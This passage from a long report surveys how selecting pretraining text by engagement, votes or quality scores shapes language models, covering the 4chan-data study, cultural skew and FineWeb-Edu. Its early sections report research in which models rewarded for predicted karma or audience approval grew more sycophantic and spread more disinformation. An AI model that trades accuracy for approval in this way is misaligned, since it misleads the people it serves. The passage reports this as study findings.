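Scott and Roberts also tried a more accurate predictor of karma, which took the subreddit and the time of posting into account. Using it as the reward made Falcon 1B worse at recognising humour, more toxic and more likely to agree with users than using the original predictor did. The results for Pythia 1B were mixed. Where and when a comment is posted affects how many votes it gets but is weak evidence of its quality, so a reward that predicts votes better can still produce a worse model.

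### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for audience approval of their sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts about news articles. The models wrote pairs of messages about the same product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, and each chose the message they preferred.

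In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. This method selects from the model's own writing, but less strongly than keeping the top half of a corpus would. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two random texts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.80 for the top half. The second method also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

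The second method made Qwen's social-media posts more popular. They won 57.5 percent of contests against the original model's posts. But the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave the death toll as at least 78.

Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4 percent of contests, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, while the other model's share rose. El and Zou report an average increase in disinformation of 71 percent across both models and both methods, but this averages percentage changes from very different starting points. If the two models count equally, the second method raised the share of posts with disinformation only from 4.7 to 5.2 percent.

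The other settings gave more consistent results. Both models made more misleading claims in sales pitches and more false ones in election messages, and used more populist language. But the simpler method raised Qwen's share of misleading pitches from 0.9 to 1.4 percent while hardly improving its sales, so some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience prefers. Training on messages picked at random would show how much of the change comes from this.

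In one case, El and Zou checked the simulated audience against real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56 percent of the time. This supports using simulated customers for sales, but they did not run the same check for social-media posts, where real users see a headline among many others and may not react at all.

Both reward experiments support the concern that approval and accuracy can diverge. They can't be used to estimate how much damage selecting text by score would do, because the models, the scores and the strength of the pressure all differ. A corpus builder who selects popular articles and then uses a reward based on votes would apply the same preference twice.

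### When bad text helps

Removing every bad text may not be the best response either. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent.

As expected, the models wrote more toxic text without correction. With 10 percent 4chan text in the training data, the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, rose from 41.4 to 49.5. But the models became better at recognising toxicity, and correction worked better on them. The table gives the ToxiGen scores after different kinds of correction, where lower is better.

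| Correction | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it writes, pushing them away from a direction associated with toxicity. This works best if the direction represents little besides toxicity. A model has more concepts than separate directions, so concepts must share directions. Li, Chen and colleagues first studied this in a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. The more often a rare pattern appeared in training, the less its direction overlapped with those of other patterns. They suggest that training on 4chan text similarly reduces the overlap between toxicity and other concepts, which would make steering work better.

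Most of the benefit came from the first 10 percent of 4chan text. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the model trained without any. Strong steering noticeably worsened the 4chan-trained model's predictions of ordinary text, more than it worsened the clean model's. With weak steering, the two models were almost equal in this respect.

Earlier work on filtering shows the same trade-off, with a smaller downside. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed the most toxic 9 percent of the Pile before training a model. The model's score for producing toxic text fell by 18.1 percent, and its score for recognising toxicity fell by 1.0 percent. Someone who didn't plan to correct the model later would probably accept this trade-off.

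The 4chan result is compatible with the damage from popular tweets. Xing and colleagues found little harm when popular tweets made up 20 percent of the text, but serious losses on long texts by 50 percent and in reasoning by 80 percent. Toxicity is also unusually easy to correct, because developers can recognise it and have tools to counter it. Popular misconceptions are harder to correct, since someone must first know which popular statements are false. Nobody has yet shown that adding misconceptions to a corpus makes a model easier to correct.

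## What a model learns about a culture from its most shared articles

A corpus can give a model a false picture of a country even if every article in it is true. Selecting articles by engagement score changes how often each subject appears, and the model learns from those frequencies. If it trains mostly on articles about scandals, it will learn to expect scandals.

### How selection changes what seems common

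Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to what comes next in the text. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the articles about a country turn out to concern a scandal, and the model gives that outcome the probability $p$. Its average penalty is

$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. A model that has learned this perfectly expects scandal exactly as often as the articles report it, whatever happens in the country itself.

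Suppose writers publish 1,000 articles about the country, and 50 of them (5 percent) are about scandal. If 40 percent of the scandal articles reach the minimum score, but only 10 percent of the other 950 do, the corpus contains 20 articles about scandal and 95 about everything else. Scandal then makes up 17 percent of the articles about the country that the model trains on.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. If scandal articles are $k$ times as likely to pass as other articles, then

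$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}}=k\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $k$ is 4, so odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19. A second filter with the same preference, such as a quality classifier that learned this preference from the selected articles, would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise scandal's share to 46 percent.

These pass rates are made up, and real ones may be closer together. If scandal articles instead had only the share advantage that Watson and colleagues measured for negative news, and share counts were spread as in the earlier calculation, scandal would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent in the top half of articles by shares, 8 percent in the top tenth and 11 percent in the top hundredth.

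Other training text also dilutes the effect. If the selected articles made up only a tenth of the training text about the country, and scandal stayed at 5 percent of the rest, its overall share would be about 6 percent instead of 17. The distortion should therefore be worst for places that the rest of the corpus hardly covers.

Subjects that attract little attention can disappear. If ten of the 1,000 articles describe a local craft and each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that none pass is 35 percent. In that case, the model would learn nothing about the craft from this source.

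This calculation leaves out two things. Articles also contain direct statements about how common something is, so a model might give the correct murder rate when asked and still put too many murders in its stories. And the original 5 percent is a share of articles, not of events. Editors prefer unusual events, so even unfiltered news gives a skewed picture of daily life.

### Whose votes count

A score also depends on who votes. In 2016, near the end of the period that WebText covers, only 4 percent of US adults used Reddit. According to Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, 71 percent of those who got news there were men, 59 percent were under 30, 47 percent called themselves liberal and 13 percent called themselves conservative. Among all US adults, 49 percent were men, 22 percent were under 30 and 24 percent called themselves liberal.

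Reddit has grown a lot since then. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26 percent of US adults use it, up from 18 percent in 2021, although Pew changed its survey method in between. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people who did not study beyond high school.

Reddit's news readers are older than they used to be, but still mostly men. Men made up 67 percent of the people who regularly get news on Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Of these users, 39 percent were under 30 and 2 percent were 65 or over. Democrats and those who leaned Democratic made up 63 percent, compared with 34 percent for Republicans.

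The pattern was much the same in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 12 percent of men and 6 percent of women regularly get news on Reddit. The share is 18 percent among adults under 30 and 1 percent among those 65 and over. Democrats are still more likely than Republicans to get news there regularly.

Reddit is also heavily American. The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025) lists 116 million daily users, of whom 51.6 million, or 44 percent, were in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

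A rough calculation shows how much an imbalance among voters can matter. Suppose 10 percent of men and 4 percent of women would vote for one article, while 4 percent of men and 10 percent of women would vote for another. With equal numbers of men and women, the two articles would get the same number of votes. If 67 percent of voters were men, the first would get about a third more votes than the second. This could decide which article reaches the top few percent, but both would easily reach a minimum of 3 votes.

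The same applies to small countries. A few people in a subreddit about their own country can lift a local article to 3 karma, but they could never outvote the millions who read the main news forums. WebText's low minimum therefore gave local articles a much better chance of being included than a ranking of all Reddit links would have.

These surveys describe people who use Reddit or get news there, but none of them counted voters. The browser study found that an active minority casts most of the votes. That minority may be more or less typical of the public than the readers are.

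### The sites that fill the corpus

The articles that passed came largely from a small number of publishers. Gururangan and colleagues found about 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText, and 1 percent of them supplied 75 percent of the documents. Those domains averaged nearly 1,900 documents each, while the rest averaged about six.

| Domain | Documents | Share of OpenWebText |
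|---|---|---|
| bbc.co.uk | 116,000 | 1.50% |
| theguardian.com | 115,000 | 1.50% |
| washingtonpost.com | 89,000 | 1.20% |
| nytimes.com | 88,000 | 1.10% |
| reuters.com | 79,000 | 1.10% |
| huffingtonpost.com | 72,000 | 0.96% |
| cnn.com | 70,000 | 0.93% |
| cbc.ca | 67,000 | 0.89% |
| dailymail.co.uk | 58,000 | 0.77% |
| go.com | 48,000 | 0.63% |

These ten domains hold about a tenth of the corpus, and all of them belong to British, American or Canadian organisations. A model trained on OpenWebText would therefore have learned about many other countries mainly from foreign news reports. Such reports can be excellent, but a British newspaper is more likely to cover an election or a disaster in Kenya than a change in the Kenyan school timetable.

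The votes did not necessarily cause this concentration. Large news organisations publish many articles, and Reddit users often link to them. Gururangan and colleagues also list blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium among the common sources, and each counts as one domain although thousands of people write there.

### Whose pages the filter keeps

A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText applies these preferences to the rest of the web. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues studied whose pages such filters keep. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where creators describe themselves, and took one other page at random from each. They then ran programs on the self-descriptions to identify each site's subject, its creator's occupation and the places mentioned.

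Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the pages, including a classifier that used OpenWebText as its reference set. When they kept only this classifier's top-scoring tenth of pages, 32 percent of pages from news and media sites remained, along with 20 percent of those from sites about software and data. The share was 43 percent for pages by people who called themselves game developers and 35 percent for data scientists' pages.

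When the filter removed only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it discarded 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and about a quarter of estate agents'. Sites about fashion, furniture and jewellery also lost more than a tenth of their pages. Many of these pages are probably advertisements, which a model may not need in large numbers. But they also show how people dress and furnish their homes, which is part of their culture.

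News survived at about three times the average rate, not far from the fourfold preference in the scandal example. Lucy and colleagues grouped the sites into 50 subjects of roughly equal size, so news would rise from about 2 percent of the pages to about 6. Much of this preference probably reflects what Reddit users post rather than how they vote.

All five of the filters that compared text with a reference set or with Wikipedia gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The filters generally scored pages by individuals higher than pages by organisations. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

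The clearest regional losses came from a different kind of program that identifies English text. One of these programs was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the lost pages mixed English with another language, and others were misclassified as foreign text because they contained unfamiliar names. Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject and length. Changing the language filter may therefore improve coverage of Asia more than changing the vote rule.

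### How social media misleads people

Psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue in a 2024 review, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, that the norms people see online tend to be more extreme than those offline, so users come to misjudge what most people in their society think. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users* quotes the review's abstract.

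Part of the reason is that a few people write most of the posts. Van Bavel, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says the most active 10 percent of users write roughly 97 percent of political tweets. On average, someone in this group would write about 290 times as many political tweets as someone outside it.

Readers also misjudge individual posts. In a survey on Twitter, the psychologist William Brady asked people how outraged they had felt when they wrote a message, and had others judge the writer's outrage from the message alone. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. Observers who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate the outrage more. In follow-up experiments, these errors led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups and to see their society as more hostile and politically extreme.

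All of this research tested people, so applying it to language models is an inference. The finding that a minority of users write most of the posts applies most directly, because it describes the text itself. Even without selection by score, a model that trains on a random sample of political tweets gets nearly all of them from that minority. Selecting by likes or retweets would also favor the moral and emotional language that the research found people prefer to share.

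Models may not misread outrage as people do. A model could learn from other text that angry words often exaggerate a writer's feelings, or it could take the words at face value. A person who reads about furious neighbours can go outside and meet calm ones, but a model has to correct its impression from other text, such as surveys, diaries and novels.

### What models learn from different media

Experiments that train models on particular news sources address the question more directly. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, started with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained copies of it further on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR), then tried to use those copies to predict how each outlet's audience would answer survey questions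 a week later.

To do this, they turned each survey question into a sentence with a blank. One said that closing most businesses was "[BLANK]" to address the outbreak, with "necessary" and "unnecessary" as the possible answers. For each answer $w$ they calculated

$$s(w)=\frac{P_{\text{news}}(w)}{P_{\text{BERT}}(w)}$$

where $P_{\text{news}}$ is the probability from the copy that had read the outlet's news and $P_{\text{BERT}}$ the probability from the original model. A score above 1 means that the week of news made the answer more likely. They also added up the probabilities of synonyms, so that "required" could count towards "necessary".

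The scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of the audience that chose each answer, compared with 0.27 for the original BERT's probabilities. The scores still helped predict the answers after Chu and colleagues accounted for each audience's age, education, race and gender. The correlation was higher for New York Times readers (0.54), 59 percent of whom got their news mainly from the web, than for the Fox News audience (0.38), where only 22 percent did. This makes sense because the models were trained on the outlets' web articles.

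A correlation of 0.46 is moderate, and it fell to 0.19 without the synonyms. The correlation also combines many questions and four audiences, so some of it may come from questions on which all the audiences largely agreed. Even so, the models evidently learned something about people's opinions from a single week of the news they followed. A corpus that takes a tenth of its text from ten news organisations would therefore probably teach a model something about their audiences' opinions too.

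In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared news with Reddit. They built six collections of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from each source, and removed text that a hate-speech detector flagged. They then further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on each collection. They gave the models the political compass test before and after this training. The test uses 62 statements to place a person on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

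| Average change in RoBERTa | Social scale | Economic scale |
|---|---|---|
| After Reddit text | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| After news | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Training on left-leaning subreddits caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit users argue more about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. That would fit the frequency mechanism, since each source would change a model most on the subjects it covers most.

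The models also reflected changes over time. Feng and colleagues split the collections at January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. The later text usually moved the models further from the political centre than the earlier text did. But longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the ends of the scale, so more of this training does not necessarily make a model more extreme.

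The training text also affected practical tasks. After further training to detect hate speech, the model trained on left-leaning subreddits correctly classified 89.8 percent of text about Black people and 85.1 percent of text about white people. The model trained on right-leaning subreddits scored 88.0 and 86.9 percent. The differences are small, but they came from text that was not openly hateful, so a toxicity filter would have let it through.

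The political compass test is a weak measure of what a model has learned about a culture. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it concentrates on Western debates and that critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. It also records the opinions a model expresses, which can differ from its estimate of what other people think. For example, a model could express liberal views and still accurately estimate how many Americans disagree with them.

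### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies only the engagement score and then measures what a model knows about a culture. Chu and colleagues varied the outlet, and Feng and colleagues varied the source and its politics. Lucy and colleagues did not train language models on the pages their filters kept.

The test described earlier, with one copy of a model trained on widely shared articles and another on matched but rarely shared ones, would also work here. Researchers would ask both copies to estimate figures that surveys and official statistics already record, such as how many people fear crime, trust their neighbours or attend religious services. If the copy trained on widely shared articles overestimated conflict and fear by more than the other, selecting articles by score would be the likely cause.

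Matching the articles by subject would hide part of the effect, though, because selecting by shares also changes which subjects get into a corpus. A third copy of the model could train on unmatched, widely shared articles. Comparing it with the copy trained on matched popular articles would show how much of the distortion comes from the choice of subjects and how much from the way popular articles treat them.

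The test would need to be repeated in other languages because all the model experiments described here used English text. Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Zhihu have different voters and ranking formulas, and censors remove some posts before many users can share them. Selecting text by score there could leave out scandals that the same rule would favour on Reddit. Results from American news sites are therefore a poor guide to what a model would learn about China from its most shared articles.

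### Popular articles are part of the culture

Widely shared articles also contain information that a model could not easily learn elsewhere. People refer to them in conversation, joke about them and argue over them for years. A model trained without them would miss many of these references and learn little about what a society finds funny or shocking. The most shared articles are probably a better source than a random sample for questions about what people were discussing in a given month, but they are a misleading record of how people live.

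Text chosen by experts or volunteers is also a skewed sample. Gururangan and colleagues point out that most Wikipedia editors are men, that few live in rural areas, and that a small number of people write most of the content. Queen Victoria is the only woman among the ten people mentioned most on English Wikipedia.

Filters that select text resembling Wikipedia also favor some writers over others. When Lucy and colleagues used Wikipedia as the reference set and kept the top tenth of pages, they kept about a third of those by sopranos and conductors. When they removed the bottom tenth, they removed a fifth of the pages by wedding planners and dental assistants, and 19 percent of those by people who described themselves as "mama". This filter removed 20 percent of home inspectors' pages, compared with 31 percent for the filter based on Reddit links.

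Books have similar gaps. The most common authors in Books3, the collection the Pile used, are American and British, and many write romances, mysteries or children's books. Feng and colleagues found that BERT and its variants, which learned partly from books, gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models, which learned more from the web. The researchers suggest older books may be the reason, but the two families also differ in design and later training, so this comparison can't show whether books caused the difference.

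Professional journalists are unrepresentative too. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population but 17 percent of newsroom staff and 13 percent of newsroom leaders, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite. They add that low pay limits who can afford to become a reporter. Journalists wrote much of what Reddit users voted on, so choosing news by editors' judgement instead of karma would remove the voters' preferences from the corpus but not the newsrooms'.

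## Selecting for writing quality, and repairing the score

Instead of selecting text by popularity, researchers can select text that careful readers would judge well written. Having editors grade billions of pages would be too expensive, so researchers usually have an AI model rate a sample and then train a smaller program to predict its ratings for the whole corpus.

### Writing style against other qualities

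Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, compared four possible meanings of quality. They showed GPT-3.5 two extracts at a time and asked which had the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which took more expertise to understand. They collected judgements on 250,000 pairs for each question and turned them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

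$$P(B\text{ beats }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the ratings of the two texts. A text rated one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and a text rated two points higher should win 88 percent.

To check GPT-3.5's style judgments, the researchers ranked ten documents by style themselves. GPT-3.5 agreed with their ranking on about 90 percent of pairs when it compared two texts, and on about 80 percent when it gave each text a mark out of ten. The test was small, and the researchers are computer scientists, not editors. GPT-3.5 also received at most 512 tokens of each text, so its style rating leaves out part of writing quality, such as how well a long article is organised.

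Wettig and colleagues then used each rating to choose 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. Every selection had the same balance of sources, such as Wikipedia and books. In one version, they took only the highest-rated texts. In the other, they drew texts at random with probability proportional to $e^{s/2}$, where $s$ is a text's rating in standard deviations. A text rated one standard deviation above another was about 1.65 times as likely to be drawn. If ratings follow a bell curve, random drawing of this kind raises the average rating by a little under 0.5 standard deviations, compared with about 1.7 for taking only the top texts.

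The table gives the average score on ten tests of reading, common sense and knowledge. A model trained on randomly chosen text scored 44.9.

| Criterion | Highest-rated texts only | Weighted random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Choosing text by style made almost no difference in the weighted draw and made results worse when the researchers took only the top texts. Choosing by educational value helped about as much as training on 50 percent more random text, which scored 46.8. Text chosen to resemble Wikipedia (42.9) or books (43.8) did worse than random text, although many builders have treated both as examples of good writing.

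Selecting for writing style did give the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, but the lead is too small to count in favour of style. Its perplexity was 8.90, compared with 8.91 to 8.93 for the other three criteria and 8.96 for random text.

Selecting for educational value may have worked partly because of how the rating prompt was worded. The prompt mentioned clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers, and several of the tests are school-style question sets. Some of the highest scores also went to texts that were about schools and universities but taught the reader nothing.

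### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

FineWeb-Edu is the result of applying a similar idea to 15 trillion tokens. Its builders asked Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They told it to focus on primary and middle school level, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a small program on these scores and kept every page it scored 3 or higher.

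A minimum score of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original. A minimum of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to Emami Gohari and colleagues. The builders chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and on tests such as HellaSwag, which covers everyday common sense.

In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and on ARC, the school science test, from 46 to 57 percent. These are large gains, but the filter selects school-level explanations, which suit tests made up of school-level questions.

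The DataComp-LM filter, which learned partly from upvoted Reddit answers, has done better still. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and another on their own dataset, using about 280 billion tokens of each. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9 on Core and 37.3 on MMLU, while theirs scored 48.9 and 50.8. The two datasets started from web pages that had been cleaned differently, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

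Developers still use the educational score. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a recent open model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's training data. It also lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages chosen by another 0-to-5 score, which measures clear logic and step-by-step solutions.

### What newer selectors measure

Selectors from 2025 and 2026 have moved further from writing quality. Meta-rater, which Xu and colleagues describe in their survey, comes closest to selecting for it. It rates text on professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and learns from experiments how much to weight each rating. It gave the most weight to educational value. QuaDMix combines several quality scores with topic labels to select text that is varied as well as highly rated.

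Other selectors examine how a model processes a text instead of rating the text. AttentionInfluence switches off the parts of a small model that look up information from earlier in a text. It favours the texts on which the model's predictions then worsen most, presumably because understanding them depends on connecting distant passages. A 2026 method compares the parts of a model that a candidate text activates with those that examples of the desired task activate.

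Xu and colleagues call an example high-quality if training on it brings the model closer to its builders' goal. The same article can therefore be high-quality for one model and useless for another that has already learned its contents. This definition is practical for model builders, but it has little to do with what an editor means by quality.

Style still affects some of these scores by accident. In a 2026 experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia, which reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7 percent of them.

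### Human judgement and link popularity

Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether each of 499 web documents would be useful for training a model. Three people judged each document, using a list of the tests that the model would face. On average, two judges agreed 71 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues then estimated how often each automatic filter would score a document that the majority had approved above one that the majority had rejected. A filter based on asking an AI model whether a page was suitable for training did this about 82 percent of the time, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on Core. Several word-based classifiers produced models that scored above 31. Both the best and the worst of these classifiers agreed with the majority about 73 percent of the time.

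Agreement with human judges therefore didn't predict which filter would work. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform, but nobody trained a model on the documents people chose, because 499 documents are far too few. The judges were also guessing at usefulness rather than grading the writing. The result shows that experts are poor at predicting what helps a model, which is a different skill from recognising good prose.

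The same project also tested PageRank, a measure of popularity that does not depend on votes. PageRank gives a website a high score if many other sites link to it, especially sites that are widely linked to. Li and colleagues divided their web pages into five equal bands by PageRank and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each.

| Training text | Core score |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all bands | 27.8 |
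| Band 1 (most linked) | 26.1 |
| Band 2 | 27.3 |
| Band 3 | 26.6 |
| Band 4 | 26.3 |
| Band 5 (least linked) | 27.1 |

Link popularity seems to be a poor guide to useful text, because the top band had the lowest score of all instead of beating the random sample. Every band did worse than the mixture, which suggests that variety matters, although some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. The test is weaker evidence about individual articles, because PageRank was assigned to whole websites. A celebrated investigation and a routine football report on the same newspaper's site would have the same PageRank.

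Adding respected sources did not always help either. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange answers, research papers and computer code, and the Core score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised the score by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text was less strictly filtered.

### Removing noise or finding the best

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, dispute the common assumption among builders that a quality classifier works because it finds more text like its reference set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several reference sets. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to science questions, but with every reference set except the science test itself, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference texts.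 One of these sets combined OpenHermes with upvoted ELI5 answers.

This follows from the classifier formula given earlier, which depends on the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{web}}$. Suppose that news reports make up 10 percent of the reference set and 5 percent of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. News is ten times as common as physics problems in the reference set, but its ratio is only 2, compared with 10 for physics problems. A strict filter would keep the physics problems and discard the news. It favors text that is rare on the web relative to the reference set, so the text it keeps is not representative of what its builders chose as good.

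Nait Saada and colleagues also compared filtered text with the reference text itself. They first used a classifier to select the top 20 percent of a web corpus, to get a reference set large enough to train on. They then trained a second classifier on that set and selected the top 1 percent of its results. The model trained on this final selection scored 53.8 percent, while the model trained directly on the reference set scored 50.1 percent.

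They conclude that filters mainly remove bad text and should not be used to select a tiny "golden" subset. The first claim is plausible, but the second fits their results less well, since the top 1 percent did better than the broader set. Their "high-quality" set was also web text chosen by a classifier, so the experiment does not show that filtered web pages are better than carefully edited books.

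A further test supports their doubt about the word "quality". They propose that training on truly cleaner text should help a model predict even dirty text better than training on the dirty text would. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when the classifier ranked the text. They therefore regard such filters as a way to match a corpus to the tests. The best result on the science test came from using that test as the reference set.

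### Two different aims

Almost all these experiments measure success by test scores. A developer may instead want a model that writes well or represents a culture fairly, and selecting text by a given criterion can serve either aim even if the resulting model scores poorly on the tests.

Multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model writes clear, graceful paragraphs. Wettig and colleagues gave their models some training on instructions, then had GPT-4 compare their written answers. Only the model trained on text selected for educational value clearly beat the one trained on randomly selected text, winning 57.3 percent of the time. This is slight evidence against selecting for style, but the models were small and GPT-4 was judging answers to instructions, not essays or stories. A better test would have editors compare longer pieces without knowing which model wrote each one.

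The educational score has the opposite problem, since selecting by it raises models' test scores but removes much of the text about a culture's everyday life. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the filter raised the share of pages on education, history and politics, and lowered the share on entertainment, film, theatre and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code better than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb, but were worse at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and general web pages.

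Wettig and colleagues found similar losses when they applied their ratings to Lucy and colleagues' collection of websites with "about" pages. They selected a tenth of the pages, so a selection rate of 10 percent is neutral.

| Rating used | Kept more often | Kept less often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art and galleries (14%), writing and books (14%) | Cars (7%), YouTubers (8%), hackers (8%) |
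| Educational value | Classroom teachers (17%), health care (14%) | Bands (6%), drummers (7%), fashion (6%) |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral researchers (22%), law (15%) | Quilters (6%), "mommy" (6%), restaurants (7%) |

With gently weighted sampling, selecting by style kept 12 percent of pages from Southern Europe but only 8 percent of those from Eastern Asia. Taking only the highest-rated pages made the imbalances much larger.

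Well-written text can also be toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that books were both the most readable and the most toxic of the sources it examines. Filtering for quality with a classifier improved the models' answers to questions but also made them produce more toxic text. Builders with several aims therefore have to measure each one separately.

### AI raters and real readers

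AI ratings remove the crowd's influence but introduce the AI's own preferences. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four engagement levels.

For a smaller test, they took one answer from each level for 900 questions and asked four AI models to rank each question's answers. The average rank correlation with the readers' votes was 0.18 for Claude, about 0 for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. When asked to pick the most popular of the four answers, the models were right 8 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

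Zhang and colleagues then asked AI models to write answers targeting each level of engagement. The higher the target, the more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation the models added. Real popular answers had more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative correlation with popularity. An AI model scored these traits, but its scores closely matched human ones on a sample of 100 questions.

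The AI raters may be right despite this disagreement, since a careful reader may also prefer a well-reasoned answer to a moving one. Even among answers to a single question, votes depend on which answer came first and on the herding described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people a real answer beside an AI-written one, people chose the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse in 60 percent of comparisons, even though they found the real answer more human-like 93 percent of the time. People who read two answers side by side may value explanation more than passing voters do.

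The study means that a corpus builder who replaced votes with AI ratings would change the bias instead of removing it. The selected text would probably contain less emotion and more spelled-out argument. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on text chosen either way, so the effect on a model is unknown.

### Correcting for exposure

A builder who wants to keep using votes can try to repair the score. One repair is to allow for how many people saw a text. *ENDEX* (2022) does this for Reddit comments by treating the reactions to the parent post as a measure of exposure:

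$$V=2R_{\text{parent}}+U_{\text{parent}}$$

Here $R$ counts replies and $U$ counts upvotes. A comment with $r$ replies then receives the adjusted count

$$r'=r+\frac{M_V}{M_r}\cdot\frac{r^2}{V}$$

where $M_V$ and $M_r$ are the median exposure and the median number of replies in the whole dataset. For illustration, suppose that $M_V$ is 50 and $M_r$ is 1. A comment with 4 replies under a quiet post ($V=20$) would have an adjusted count of 44, while one with 4 replies under a busy post ($V=2{,}000$) would have 4.4.

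The next step limits the influence of very high counts by converting each one to $x/(x+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the median. With a median of 1, the two comments would score 0.98 and 0.81, a much smaller difference. The method then combines replies and upvotes with the emotion in the replies and signs that readers paid attention, giving upvotes the smallest weight. It also subtracts points for controversy and adds points for positive replies.

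The researchers used these scores to train a program that rates how engaging a conversation is, not to choose pretraining text. On 150 Reddit examples, its ratings correlated with people's judgements at about 0.4. The main experiments compare the four signals with one another. They don't compare adjusted counts with raw ones, so they don't measure how much the exposure correction helps.

A link posted to a subreddit has no parent post, so a builder choosing articles would need another measure of exposure, such as Stoddard's estimate based on an article's position on the page. If voters prefer sensational articles, any such correction would also make the score reflect that preference more strongly.

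### Comparing within a community

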